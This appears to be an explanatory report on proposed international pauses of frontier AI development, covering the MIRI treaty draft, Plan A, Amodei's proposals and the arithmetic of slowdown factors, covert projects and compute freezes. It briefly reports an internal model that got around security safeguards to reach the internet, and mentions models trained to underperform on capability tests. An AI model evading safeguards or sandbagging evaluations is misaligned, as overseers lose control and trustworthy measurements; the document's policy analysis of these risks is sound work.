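# How much an international pause could slow AI development

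## What an AI development pause is and what has been proposed

An AI development pause is an agreed halt to advancing the most capable AI systems. The halt may be total or apply only above a set limit, and people can usually keep using existing systems. Advocates mostly fear that companies will build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, before anyone knows how to control it. Some also hope that a pause would hold back cyberattacks, biological weapons or sudden mass unemployment. Proposals range from a six-week delay inside one company to a worldwide halt lasting decades. In early December 2026, no country or group of countries had a binding pause in force.

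### How developers make frontier AI

The frontier is the capability of the most capable AI system at a given time. A system at the frontier is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers called weights. During a training run, computers feed data to the network, compare its output with a target and adjust the weights to bring the next output closer. Developers first pre-train a model on a broad mass of data. They then post-train it, which turns a text predictor into a system that follows instructions and carries out long tasks. When people later use the model, computers run it with its weights fixed, a process called inference. The same chips can do both training and inference, so an inspector can't tell from the chips alone whether anyone is breaking a rule.

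Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train, run and experiment on AI systems. They measure the work in a training run in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. They usually measure capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of an Nvidia H100, a chip specialized for AI. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format common in training. If a developer gets half of that in practice, 10,000 H100s would finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over three weeks, while 16 would need about 40 years. This is why frontier developers build data centers, which supply power, cooling and fast connections to many thousands of chips.

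Researchers are the other large input. Before a company commits to a big training run, its researchers test ideas in many smaller ones and keep what works. These experiments produce algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let developers reach the same capability with less compute. A rule based on chip counts or FLOP does not directly limit this progress.

### Kinds of pause

A total halt forbids all work that would advance the AI frontier. A cap on training size forbids only training runs above a set number of FLOP. Developers can still use better methods to get more out of each permitted run, so the permitted frontier, which is the capability of the best system built within the rules, keeps rising even when everyone complies. Some designs also ban certain research, such as work on more efficient training, to limit the improvements that a cap allows. Governments must then police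 ideas and conversations, which leave fewer traces than data centers do.

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a speed limit on AI development that sets no ceiling. He urged Congress to bar developers from using their latest models to train future ones for 60 to 90 days, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. The regulator could lengthen the wait, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Amodei is concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones with little or no human involvement, and the wait would give human researchers time to study each model first. How much it would slow progress depends on how much developers need the newest model for their research, because they could keep using the previous one.

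Other proposals would make a pause depend on test results. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, describes a scheme in which developers pause whenever a model fails an evaluation for dangerous capabilities. On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested a related approach that would limit how far AI may exceed human capabilities and put safeguards in place before systems cross each successive threshold.

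Companies can pause voluntarily without a law, as happened several times in 2026. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized internet access, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. The company said the pause hurt it competitively. Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment (making a model's behavior match its developers' intentions). Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable.

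These pauses are narrow. Mynavi News reports that smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues during the delay, so the company's researchers can keep improving methods for the postponed run. Outsiders also cannot check the dates. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic's share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in October. The blogger accepts that there was some delay, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is substantial by that standard, but short compared with the years that the international proposals aim for.

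### The MIRI agreement

The most detailed treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains fifteen draft articles under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop AI capabilities from advancing toward superintelligence, potentially for decades. Existing AI applications would stay in use.

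The United States and China would form an Executive Council that decides by unanimous consent, and other states could join the agreement later. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, approve training runs and update definitions day to day. Scher and colleagues insist that both countries take part because they think a halt by only one would not last. Based on judgment rather than measurement, they estimate that the United States would gain about six months by pausing alone before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a US-Chinese pause without global enforcement would hold for perhaps a couple of years until the next competitor arrived.

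MIRI's *Summary* of the draft gives four numerical limits:

| What the rule covers | Limit | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Any training run | Above 10²² FLOP | The developer must report the run, obtain approval and accept monitoring |
| Post-training | Above 10²³ FLOP | The agreement prohibits it |
| Any training run | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | The agreement prohibits it |
| Chips held together | More than 16 H100-equivalents | The owner must move them to a monitored facility |

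These limits are well below the frontier. By MIRI's count, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, ten times the prohibited level. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early that year, took about 4 × 10²⁴, also above the limit. Under the draft, companies could keep running their present models but could not train new ones on the same scale. Scher and colleagues chose low numbers because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because algorithmic progress makes a run of a given size more capable each year. The technical body could lower the thresholds as methods improve.

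The limit on chips helps enforce the limits on training. At the speeds assumed above, sixteen H100s would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a small private cluster would be a slow way to break the outright ban. The same cluster would pass 10²² FLOP in about two weeks and 10²³ in about five months. For runs of those sizes, enforcing the rules on reporting and post-training would depend on honest declarations or some other way of detecting the runs.

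Monitoring would rely on the small number of firms that make the hardware. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC fabricates them, and TSMC depends on machines that only ASML makes. The coalition would track new chips from the factory, locate existing ones through intelligence work and domestic law enforcement, and gather them into facilities where inspectors have physical access. It would also develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips so that owners could run approved models with fewer inspections. Any signatory could request a challenge inspection, which would take place at short notice.

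The research restrictions cover work that would bring general-purpose systems closer to superintelligence, greatly reduce the compute needed to train them, or weaken verification, such as methods for spreading a training run over many distant sites. They also cover work on more efficient AI chips. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis remain unrestricted. MIRI cites as a precedent the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain nuclear knowledge secret as soon as someone produced it. The coalition would verify compliance through interviews and whistleblowers, among other means. If a state or company tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military action. Members must give twelve months' notice before leaving, and during that time the others may act to ensure that the departing member keeps no capacity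 to pursue superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues concede that the draft would mean losing useful AI capabilities and the American lead, could expose sensitive information to inspectors, and would create some openings for authoritarian abuse. In 2025 they believed it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that further advances could undermine it. They also wrote that the political will to adopt it did not yet exist.

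### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that also wrote *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario that the group recommends and considers plausible enough to aim for. In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, a pause begins in 2035, and development restarts in 2040. Superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without government action, so the plan gains ten years. That figure depends as much on the assumed date of 2030 as on the strength of the deal.

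Plan A also differs from the MIRI draft in what it restrains. According to readers who discussed the scenario with its authors, compute keeps growing while the deal holds back algorithmic progress, so most of the remaining progress comes from large data centers, which inspectors can see. One commenter favored the reverse, heavily restricting the supply of chips and letting research on methods continue as fast as the shortage allows. He guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios, but didn't show how he got that figure.

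The sharpest dispute in that discussion concerned secrecy. Plan A requires that research ideas be open to the public. A critic objected that someone might publish a method efficient enough to run a superhuman system on modest hardware, and controlling data centers would then achieve little. He wanted legal penalties for spreading such knowledge. The Plan A side replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and the developers' arguments for safety. Another participant noted that secrecy would not be enough either, because if the US and Chinese governments both held an efficient method, each could use it without the other's knowledge. The deal would then survive only if both feared the technology enough not to use it. This objection applies equally to the MIRI draft if its research ban fails.

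### The political position in December 2026

The idea of a pause became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No leading laboratory did so. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, considers the request premature, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks of later ones. He now thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

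That essay, from September 2026, sets out three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and the pace of progress. Governments would seek whatever agreements with authoritarian states they can verify. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that powerful AI has great benefits and that developers can build it safely. He would still let the US government halt a particular model that is too dangerous.

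Lifland (2026), who co-wrote Plan A, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that this does not go far enough, because safety requires many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China can supply. He wants AI research and development to stop as soon as possible, partly as a signal to Beijing, while the two governments negotiate a deal like Plan A or the MIRI draft. Much of the disagreement depends on how long the safety work will take. Domestic rules might supply most of the time needed if the work takes a year or two, but not if it takes ten.

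American policy is less strict than either Amodei's or Lifland's position, but closer to Amodei's. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September, is voluntary and encourages outside evaluation of the kind Amodei proposed. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a federal department to police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, September 23, 2026). Democratic victories in the November midterm elections have made some safety legislation more likely, but Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

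In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, and said they had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

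Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Trump spoke of "moderate regulations" that the countries would work on together, and Xi called for closer coordination against AI risks. None of these accounts mentions a separate session of the dialogue or any talks on limits to training. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

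MIRI's path to a treaty starts with modest steps like the incident channel and the spoken understanding on military decisions. The two powers would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and would track their own chips. They would then open secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs. They would negotiate verifiable limits on training only after these steps.

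## What it means to slow AI progress by a given factor

The slowdown factor is the progress AI would have made over a period without an agreement, divided by the progress it makes with one. If AI advances only as far in five years under the agreement as it would have in one year without it, the factor is five. The unit is a year of normal progress, meaning what developers would achieve in a year without restrictions.

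Some proposals state their goal as a slowdown factor, and others as a delay. The LessWrong post *an ai slowdown is better than a pause* suggests spreading the progress AI made in 2025 over 5 to 10 years, a factor of 5 to 10. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given capability level appear, and the same group's Plan A aims for a ten-year delay. People also describe agreements by the length of the pause or the share of participants who comply, and these four numbers can differ widely for the same agreement.

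### Delay, pause length and compliance

If a pause slows AI progress by a constant factor of k, a system that was c years away will take k × c years to arrive, a delay of (k − 1) × c years. For example, a factor of 10 delays a system that was one year away by nine years, and one that was four years away by 36 years.

Those figures assume the rule lasts until the system arrives. If the rule ends after T years and progress returns to its normal speed, the delay is T × (1 − 1/k), which is always less than T. A five-year rule gives 2.5 years of delay at a factor of 2, 4.5 years at a factor of 10, and 4.95 years at a factor of 100. Very large factors therefore add little delay when the rule is short.

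The factor can also vary from month to month. One commenter on the LessWrong post preferred a series of complete halts, each lasting until scientists properly understood the strongest existing systems. These halts could slow progress by the same average factor as a constant, slower pace would.

A total pause delays AI progress by its full length only if work resumes at the speed it had when it stopped. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* argues that hardware would keep improving during a pause, so companies would make one large jump when it ended. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) estimates the size of this effect by modeling an 18-month stretch from an AI that automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model, compute doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of compute. By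 Gan's formula, a 12-month pause at the start delays the end of the stretch by only about five months, because the company resumes with four times the compute. The same pause a year into the stretch delays it by about nine months. These results depend on chip supply growing throughout the pause, which an agreement might prevent.

Cutting an input by some factor also doesn't cut progress by the same factor. In one of Gan's examples, a regulator lowers the share of compute that a company may spend on improving its models from 50 percent to 7.7 percent, a cut of about 6.5 times. Research capacity at any given date falls by the square root of that, about 2.5 times. Because total compute keeps growing, the company makes 18 months of normal progress in 30 months, a slowdown of about 1.7 times. Gan's "slowdown factor" is the 2.5-fold drop in research capacity, so readers comparing figures from different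 papers need to check which ratio each figure measures.

Compliance rates are even more misleading. They measure the share of companies, chips or training runs that comply with the rule, whereas the frontier depends on the single most capable system. If 99 of a hundred equally advanced companies stop and the last continues at normal speed, the frontier advances almost as fast as before, and the slowdown factor is close to 1. If the 1 percent who cheat are instead hobbyists with a few chips each, compliance is still 99 percent, but the frontier may not move at all.

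Measuring compliance by share of compute is more informative than measuring it by share of companies, but 99 percent compliance still doesn't mean a hundredfold slowdown. In a summary of Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99 percent of AI-relevant compute is in large data centers that owners could declare. Suppose research stops in all of them and one hidden project gathers the remaining 1 percent. Under Gan's square-root assumption, a project with a hundredth of the compute progresses at a tenth of the speed, so once it reaches the frontier, AI progress is slowed by a factor of 10.

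Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, considers how quickly better methods would let a violator catch up with a paused leader. He uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a violator with 1 percent of the leader's compute would match the leader in about four and a half years, and one with 10 percent in a little over two. Carlsmith expects methods to improve more slowly during a real pause because researchers would have less compute for experiments, but he adds that AI systems doing the research could speed up progress.

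### How a covert project overtakes the permitted frontier

The world's frontier is the most advanced of three things: the permitted frontier, the best covert project, and the best project in a country outside the agreement. The world's slowdown factor therefore depends on how fast the leading one progresses, and which one leads can change.

Suppose an agreement holds permitted progress to one tenth of normal speed, and a covert project starts one year of normal progress behind and runs at one third of normal speed. The project would catch up in three years if the permitted frontier stood still. Because the frontier keeps advancing, the project needs about 4.3 years. After t years, measured in years of normal progress, the frontier has advanced by t/10 and the project is at t/3 − 1, and these are equal when t is 30/7.

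| Years under the agreement | Permitted frontier | Covert project | Slowdown factor for the world | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | −0.33 | 10 | 1.8 |
| 4.3 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 10 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 7.5 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.33 | 4.3 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 5.67 | 3.5 | 14.3 |

The middle columns give positions in years of normal progress, counted from the frontier on the day the agreement begins. Over five years, the world's slowdown factor is 5 divided by 0.67, or 7.5. Over ten, it is 10 divided by 2.33, or about 4.3. (The overtaking also happens after about 4.3 years, but this is a coincidence.) Over longer periods, the average falls toward 3, the covert project's own factor. Inspectors who look only at declared data centers would measure a factor of 10 throughout.

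Stricter limits on those who comply would not help after the first few years. If the agreement stopped permitted work completely, the covert project would take the lead after 3 years instead of 4.3 years, and the ten-year factor would still be 4.3. Halving the covert project's speed to one sixth of normal would have a much larger effect, because the project would then need 15 years to overtake permitted work, and the ten-year factor would stay at 10.

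A covert project that starts g years of normal progress behind permitted work overtakes it after g/(q − p) years, where q is the project's speed and p is the permitted speed, both as fractions of normal. If q is no greater than p, the project never overtakes. The formula treats q as fixed, but a covert project that copies from permitted work slows as it catches up, because it has less left to copy. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower whose speed is the sum of its own research and an amount of copying proportional to the gap. The follower eventually overtakes the leader if its own research is faster than the leader's progress, and otherwise never does.

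Copying can greatly change the result in this example. If half of the covert project's initial speed comes from copying, its own research runs at one sixth of normal speed, and Gan's equation gives an overtaking time of about 7.5 years. If its own research supplies less than three tenths of its initial speed, it never overtakes, because that research runs at less than a tenth of normal speed. In Gan's main scenario, copying supplies 81 percent of a rival's initial progress. That would leave 19 percent for the rival's own research, well below three tenths. But Gan derived the 81 percent from an assumed six-month lag and an assumed 12-month catch-up time, not from measurements, and it describes a country racing openly, not a hidden project.

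### Measuring progress and choosing a baseline

Applying any of this to real systems requires measuring how far AI has advanced. One option is a capability index, which combines scores on many tests into a single number. The AI Futures Project suggests that the US government use something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, and tighten or loosen its limits as the number changes. The group would give more weight to risky abilities, such as automating AI research, and include private tests that developers cannot prepare for. A company might still train its models to underperform on the tests. The group thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the models further on the tested tasks and by having AI auditors check the company's research for signs of it. Even if no company does this, equal increases in the index may not mean equal increases in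 danger.

Another option is to measure progress by the task horizon, as METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, does. The horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes in half of its attempts. This measure is easier to interpret, but the slowdown factor depends on whether progress is counted in doublings or in hours. If the horizon would double twice a year without a rule but doubles only once in five years under it, the rule reduces ten doublings to one, a factor of 10. In hours, the horizon grows twofold instead of 1,024-fold, so the same rule appears to cut the gain by a factor of more than a thousand. Doublings are the better count because they convert directly into years of normal progress, as long as the doubling time is steady. The measure stops working when models can complete nearly all the longest tasks in the test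 set.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Analysts can estimate it even for a project whose models they have never tested, but to do so they have to estimate the efficiency of the project's algorithms, which is uncertain even for published work. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, with a 95 percent range of 5 to 14 months.

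That uncertainty affects the baseline, the progress that would have occurred without an agreement. Gan cites an estimate that the compute used to train models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Combined with Ho's central figure, this gives about 3.5 doublings of effective compute a year. An agreement that allowed 0.35 doublings a year would therefore slow progress by a factor of 10. Across Ho's range, the factor for the same agreement would be anywhere from 8 to 13. That range covers only error in measuring past progress. Once an agreement begins, nobody can observe how fast AI would have progressed without it, and AI systems doing AI research might have made progress much faster in later years than in earlier ones. In that case, a rule that held AI to its present pace would have a factor of 1 at first and a higher one every year after.

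The slowdown factor can depend heavily on when superintelligence would have arrived without a pause. In Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, superintelligence is one year away when an international deal begins in 2029, and the deal stretches that year to eleven, a factor of 11. If superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2035, the same deal with the same arrival date of 2040 would have stretched six years to eleven. The factor would then be 1.8, and the delay would be five years instead of ten.

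An average factor also doesn't show when the extra time comes. The AI Futures Project compares fixed limits on research compute with a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old for AI research. The compute limits add most of their extra time while AI systems are still relatively weak. Under the nine-month rule, progress is faster at that stage and slower later, when the group thinks extra time is more valuable because the risks are higher and stronger AIs can help with safety research.

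None of these measures accounts for covert projects. Evaluators can test only the models they have access to, so they measure how much progress has slowed among the most advanced permitted models. The slowdown factor for the whole world cannot be higher than this, but it may be lower if a covert project has more advanced models.

### Five premises behind a large slowdown

Anyone who claims that an agreement would slow AI by a large factor needs five things to be true:

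1. The agreement covers everyone able to reach the frontier.
2. It restricts the inputs that matter for progress.
3. Someone detects violations.
4. Governments answer those violations in time.
5. All of this lasts for the whole period to which the factor applies.

If each of the five premises independently had an 80 percent chance of holding, the chance that all five hold would be about one in three. This calculation is too crude to serve as a forecast, because each premise can hold in part and the premises affect one another. For example, quick detection leaves more time for a slow response.

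Leaving a country out of a pause weakens the slowdown most when that country is close to the frontier. In the earlier example, a non-member that starts one year behind and continues at normal speed passes the permitted frontier after about 13 months, so the ten-year factor is 1.1. For this reason, *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that sustained restraint of almost any kind requires international verification and mutual assurance. But a non-member would probably slow down too. The AI Futures Project expects restraint by US companies to slow Chinese companies as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and less to steal. In the scenario from *Agreements Have a Clock*, a leader that stops with a six-month lead stays ahead for a year. A partial pause may therefore delay progress by months, but is unlikely to delay it by a decade unless the countries left out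 lack the chips or researchers to reach the frontier.

Scher and colleagues point out that if the agreement restricts only compute or only algorithms, capabilities still improve through the other. At the growth rates above, freezing compute while algorithms improved at their recent pace would leave 1.5 of the 3.5 yearly doublings, slowing progress by a factor of about 2.3. Freezing algorithms while compute grew would leave 2 doublings, a slowdown of 1.75. The first figure is probably too low, because researchers need compute to find better algorithms.

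Imperfect detection may still deter cheating. In Gan's example, a 32 percent chance of catching a secret advance in time is just enough to make cheating unattractive, because each country gains so much from mutual restraint. The payoffs behind that number are illustrative, and a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Deterrence also fails with leaders who do not believe that advanced AI is dangerous and so see less to lose. Carlsmith worries most about a state-backed effort to improve algorithms on chips that have escaped monitoring. He thinks the surveillance needed to rule out such projects with high confidence would itself be frightening.

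Detection limits the damage only if the response comes early enough. In the earlier example, a government that shuts down the covert project after three years has lost nothing, because the project has only just reached the level where the permitted frontier began. After eight years, the project is 1.67 years of normal progress past that level, and permitted work would not get that far until year 17. Closing the data center then stops further advances, but the capability remains if anyone keeps a copy of the weights. According to Gan, the time to detect a violation plus the time to act on it must be shorter than the violator's catch-up time. In one of Gan's cases, a follower that begins to cheat a year into the pause needs 8.6 months to catch up, so discovering the violation after ten months is too late.

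If an agreement ends early, its slowdown factor over the longer run falls sharply, but much of the delay can remain. If a tenfold slowdown collapses after five years and progress returns to normal speed, AI makes 5.5 years of normal progress in ten. The ten-year factor is only 1.8, but every later system still arrives 4.5 years late. That delay shrinks if companies then move faster than normal. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* notes that compute in Plan A grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and all of it would be available for a race if the deal broke down. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, a post by one of the scenario's writers, rates the breakdown of the deal as a bigger and more underrated risk than covert projects. Carlsmith doubts that restrictions could hold for decades, mainly because limits on algorithms research are so hard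 to verify. But he thinks a large coalition limiting compute could be reasonably confident of holding off the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, and he expects those years to be the most valuable for safety research.

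## How much of AI progress a pause can restrict

AI progress depends on compute, algorithms and data. If a pause froze compute while algorithms and data kept improving at their recent pace, AI would probably advance about half as fast. A tenfold slowdown would also require algorithmic progress to fall to a quarter of its former rate or less. Researchers disagree about whether a compute shortage alone would cause such a fall.

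### How fast each input grows

Compute is the easiest input to measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year since 2010, and that the world's stock of AI chips grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year. Developers have published little about their training runs since 2024, so the recent growth rate of training compute is less certain.

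A pause could freeze either the size of training runs or the number of chips. In 2024, OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research compute for the final training runs of its public models and the other 90 percent for experiments. A cap on the size of a run would not restrict most of those experiments, provided that each stayed below the cap, whereas a cap on chips would limit the compute available for all of them.

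Analysts can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they work out how much more capable models have become, subtract the part that extra compute explains, and credit the rest to better methods. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a post from February 2026, uses that gap to estimate that each year developers need between a half and a fifth as much compute as the year before to get the same result.

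Several other estimates fall in that range. The eight-month halving time in the previous section, equivalent to a gain of nearly 3 times a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers pre-training up to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists this estimate alongside Amodei's guess of about 4 times a year and a study of open models that found about 3 times.

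Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated algorithmic progress at about 6 times a year, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. From 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks, they fitted a capability number to each model and a difficulty to each benchmark, which let them compare models that had no benchmarks in common. They then used three families of Meta's Llama models to measure how much capability rises with compute alone, since the models in a family share a training recipe and differ in compute. They counted any further rise at the frontier as algorithmic progress. The result depends heavily on the choice of family, as two of them imply a gain of 4 or 5 times a year and the third implies 20. The full range runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

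Epoch AI's post gives a best guess of a factor of 10 a year once post-training is included, with an 80 percent chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. The writer says he might give a different number on another day.

The highest estimate, 16 to 60 times a year, comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Unlike the other estimates, it measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability fell between 2023 and 2025. It is a better measure of how fast rivals catch up than of how fast the frontier moves, because followers can train on the output of stronger models, which the leader doesn't have. It may also be too high, because developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data over time.

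All of these estimates count better data as algorithmic progress. Epoch AI discusses an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge that data accounts for most of the measured gain. Developers have replaced raw web text with filtered and partly synthetic text, and the leading companies spend billions of dollars on data. Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, shows how much compute better data can save. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute.

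Nobody has published a reliable growth rate for data alone, so the calculations below include data growth in the figure for algorithmic progress. A freeze on compute would restrict data growth only loosely, because companies could still generate text with existing models and pay people to write training problems.

### What a compute freeze achieves

Each time effective compute multiplies by a given factor, capability on an index such as Epoch's rises by roughly the same amount, so it makes sense to add the inputs as logarithms. If compute grows 5 times a year and algorithms improve 3 times a year, effective compute grows by ln 5 + ln 3 = 1.61 + 1.10 = 2.71 log units a year. Freezing compute removes the 1.61 and leaves 1.10, so progress slows by a factor of 2.71/1.10, or about 2.5. The 2.3 in the previous section came from slightly lower growth rates.

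The slowdown factor is (c + a)/(r × a), where c is the yearly growth of compute and a is the yearly improvement in algorithms, both in log units. The speed of algorithmic progress during the freeze, as a fraction of its speed before, is r. The table assumes compute would otherwise grow fivefold each year.

| Yearly algorithmic gain before the freeze | Slowdown if algorithms continue at full speed | Slowdown if their progress halves | Speed that algorithms may keep for a tenfold slowdown |
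|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 | 6.6 | 33% |
| 3 times | 2.5 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 6 times | 1.9 | 3.8 | 19% |
| 10 times | 1.7 | 3.4 | 17% |
| 50 times | 1.4 | 2.8 | 14% |

A compute freeze therefore achieves less if algorithms are improving quickly. Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress is 2 to 50 times a year. A freeze that doesn't restrict algorithms slows overall progress by a factor of 3.3 at the low end of that range and 1.4 at the high end.

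Ho and colleagues offer a check that doesn't require a growth rate for compute. In their data, frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, and they estimate that it would still have risen by about 0.3 units a year with training compute held fixed, a slowdown by a factor of about 1.8. Their range for the fixed-compute figure is 0.1 to 0.5, so the factor could be anywhere from 1.1 to 5.5.

How much a freeze slows progress also depends on how fast compute would have grown without it. If compute would have grown only as fast as the chip stock recently has, 3.3 times a year, a freeze slows progress by a factor of 2.1 instead of 2.5. If compute would only have doubled each year, the factor is 1.6. Such a slowdown in compute growth is plausible. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) notes that OpenAI's own spending projections imply slower growth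 in compute from about 2028.

### Whether algorithms need growing compute

The calculation so far treats r as a number we can choose freely. But a freeze would change r, because a shortage of chips limits how many ideas researchers can test and at what scale.

Developers have found many useful ideas using little compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study by Peter Barnett of the innovations used in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had found around half of them using less than 8 H100-equivalents, half of what the MIRI draft would let anyone own without monitoring. However, the study counts minor and major improvements equally, and Scher adds that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Researchers who want to advance the frontier need larger experiments to tell which ideas will work at scale.

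Recent progress suggests that AI can improve without larger training runs, but not necessarily without more chips. Epoch AI observes that capabilities rose over the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and considers better data the more likely explanation. But the world's chip stock kept growing rapidly in that period, so researchers probably had far more compute for experiments.

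The best evidence that algorithmic progress depends on compute comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), who retrained small models with old and new methods in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a higher level, which takes a larger run. The transformer's advantage grows with scale, whereas the other improvements they tested on transformers each gave less than a twofold gain, which was about the same at every size.

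Gundlach and colleagues extend these curves to the largest training runs of 2023 and account for a 3,360-fold efficiency gain since 2012. Measured in logarithms, 88 percent of that gain comes from two changes whose benefit depends on scale: the switch to transformers, and a later correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

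The 88 percent is not the share of progress that a freeze would remove. When the transformer appeared in 2017, it was already about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at that year's scale. If governments had frozen compute then, developers could still have switched to the transformer and gained that efficiency. They would have lost the later growth in its advantage, which reached 352 times at 2023 scale even for an early version of the transformer. A freeze removes the part of measured progress that comes from running known methods at larger scale, and it makes methods that only work well at large scale harder to discover.

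That part could be large. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of increasingly large transformer models appears to gain 63 percent in efficiency every year when compared with an LSTM, but nothing when compared with an ordinary transformer. Some of the "3 times a year" gain in the freeze calculation may therefore come from growth in compute.

The study has serious limits. Its experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters, and its conclusions about frontier models extrapolate over several orders of magnitude. It leaves out post-training and everything since 2023, and it takes its figures for data from other papers. *Algorithmic progress in language models* reached the opposite conclusion on scale. Its statistical model allowed the returns to larger runs to change over time, and the change was negligible. But it relied on published results from many developers, and a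 controlled comparison is better suited to isolating the effect of one method.

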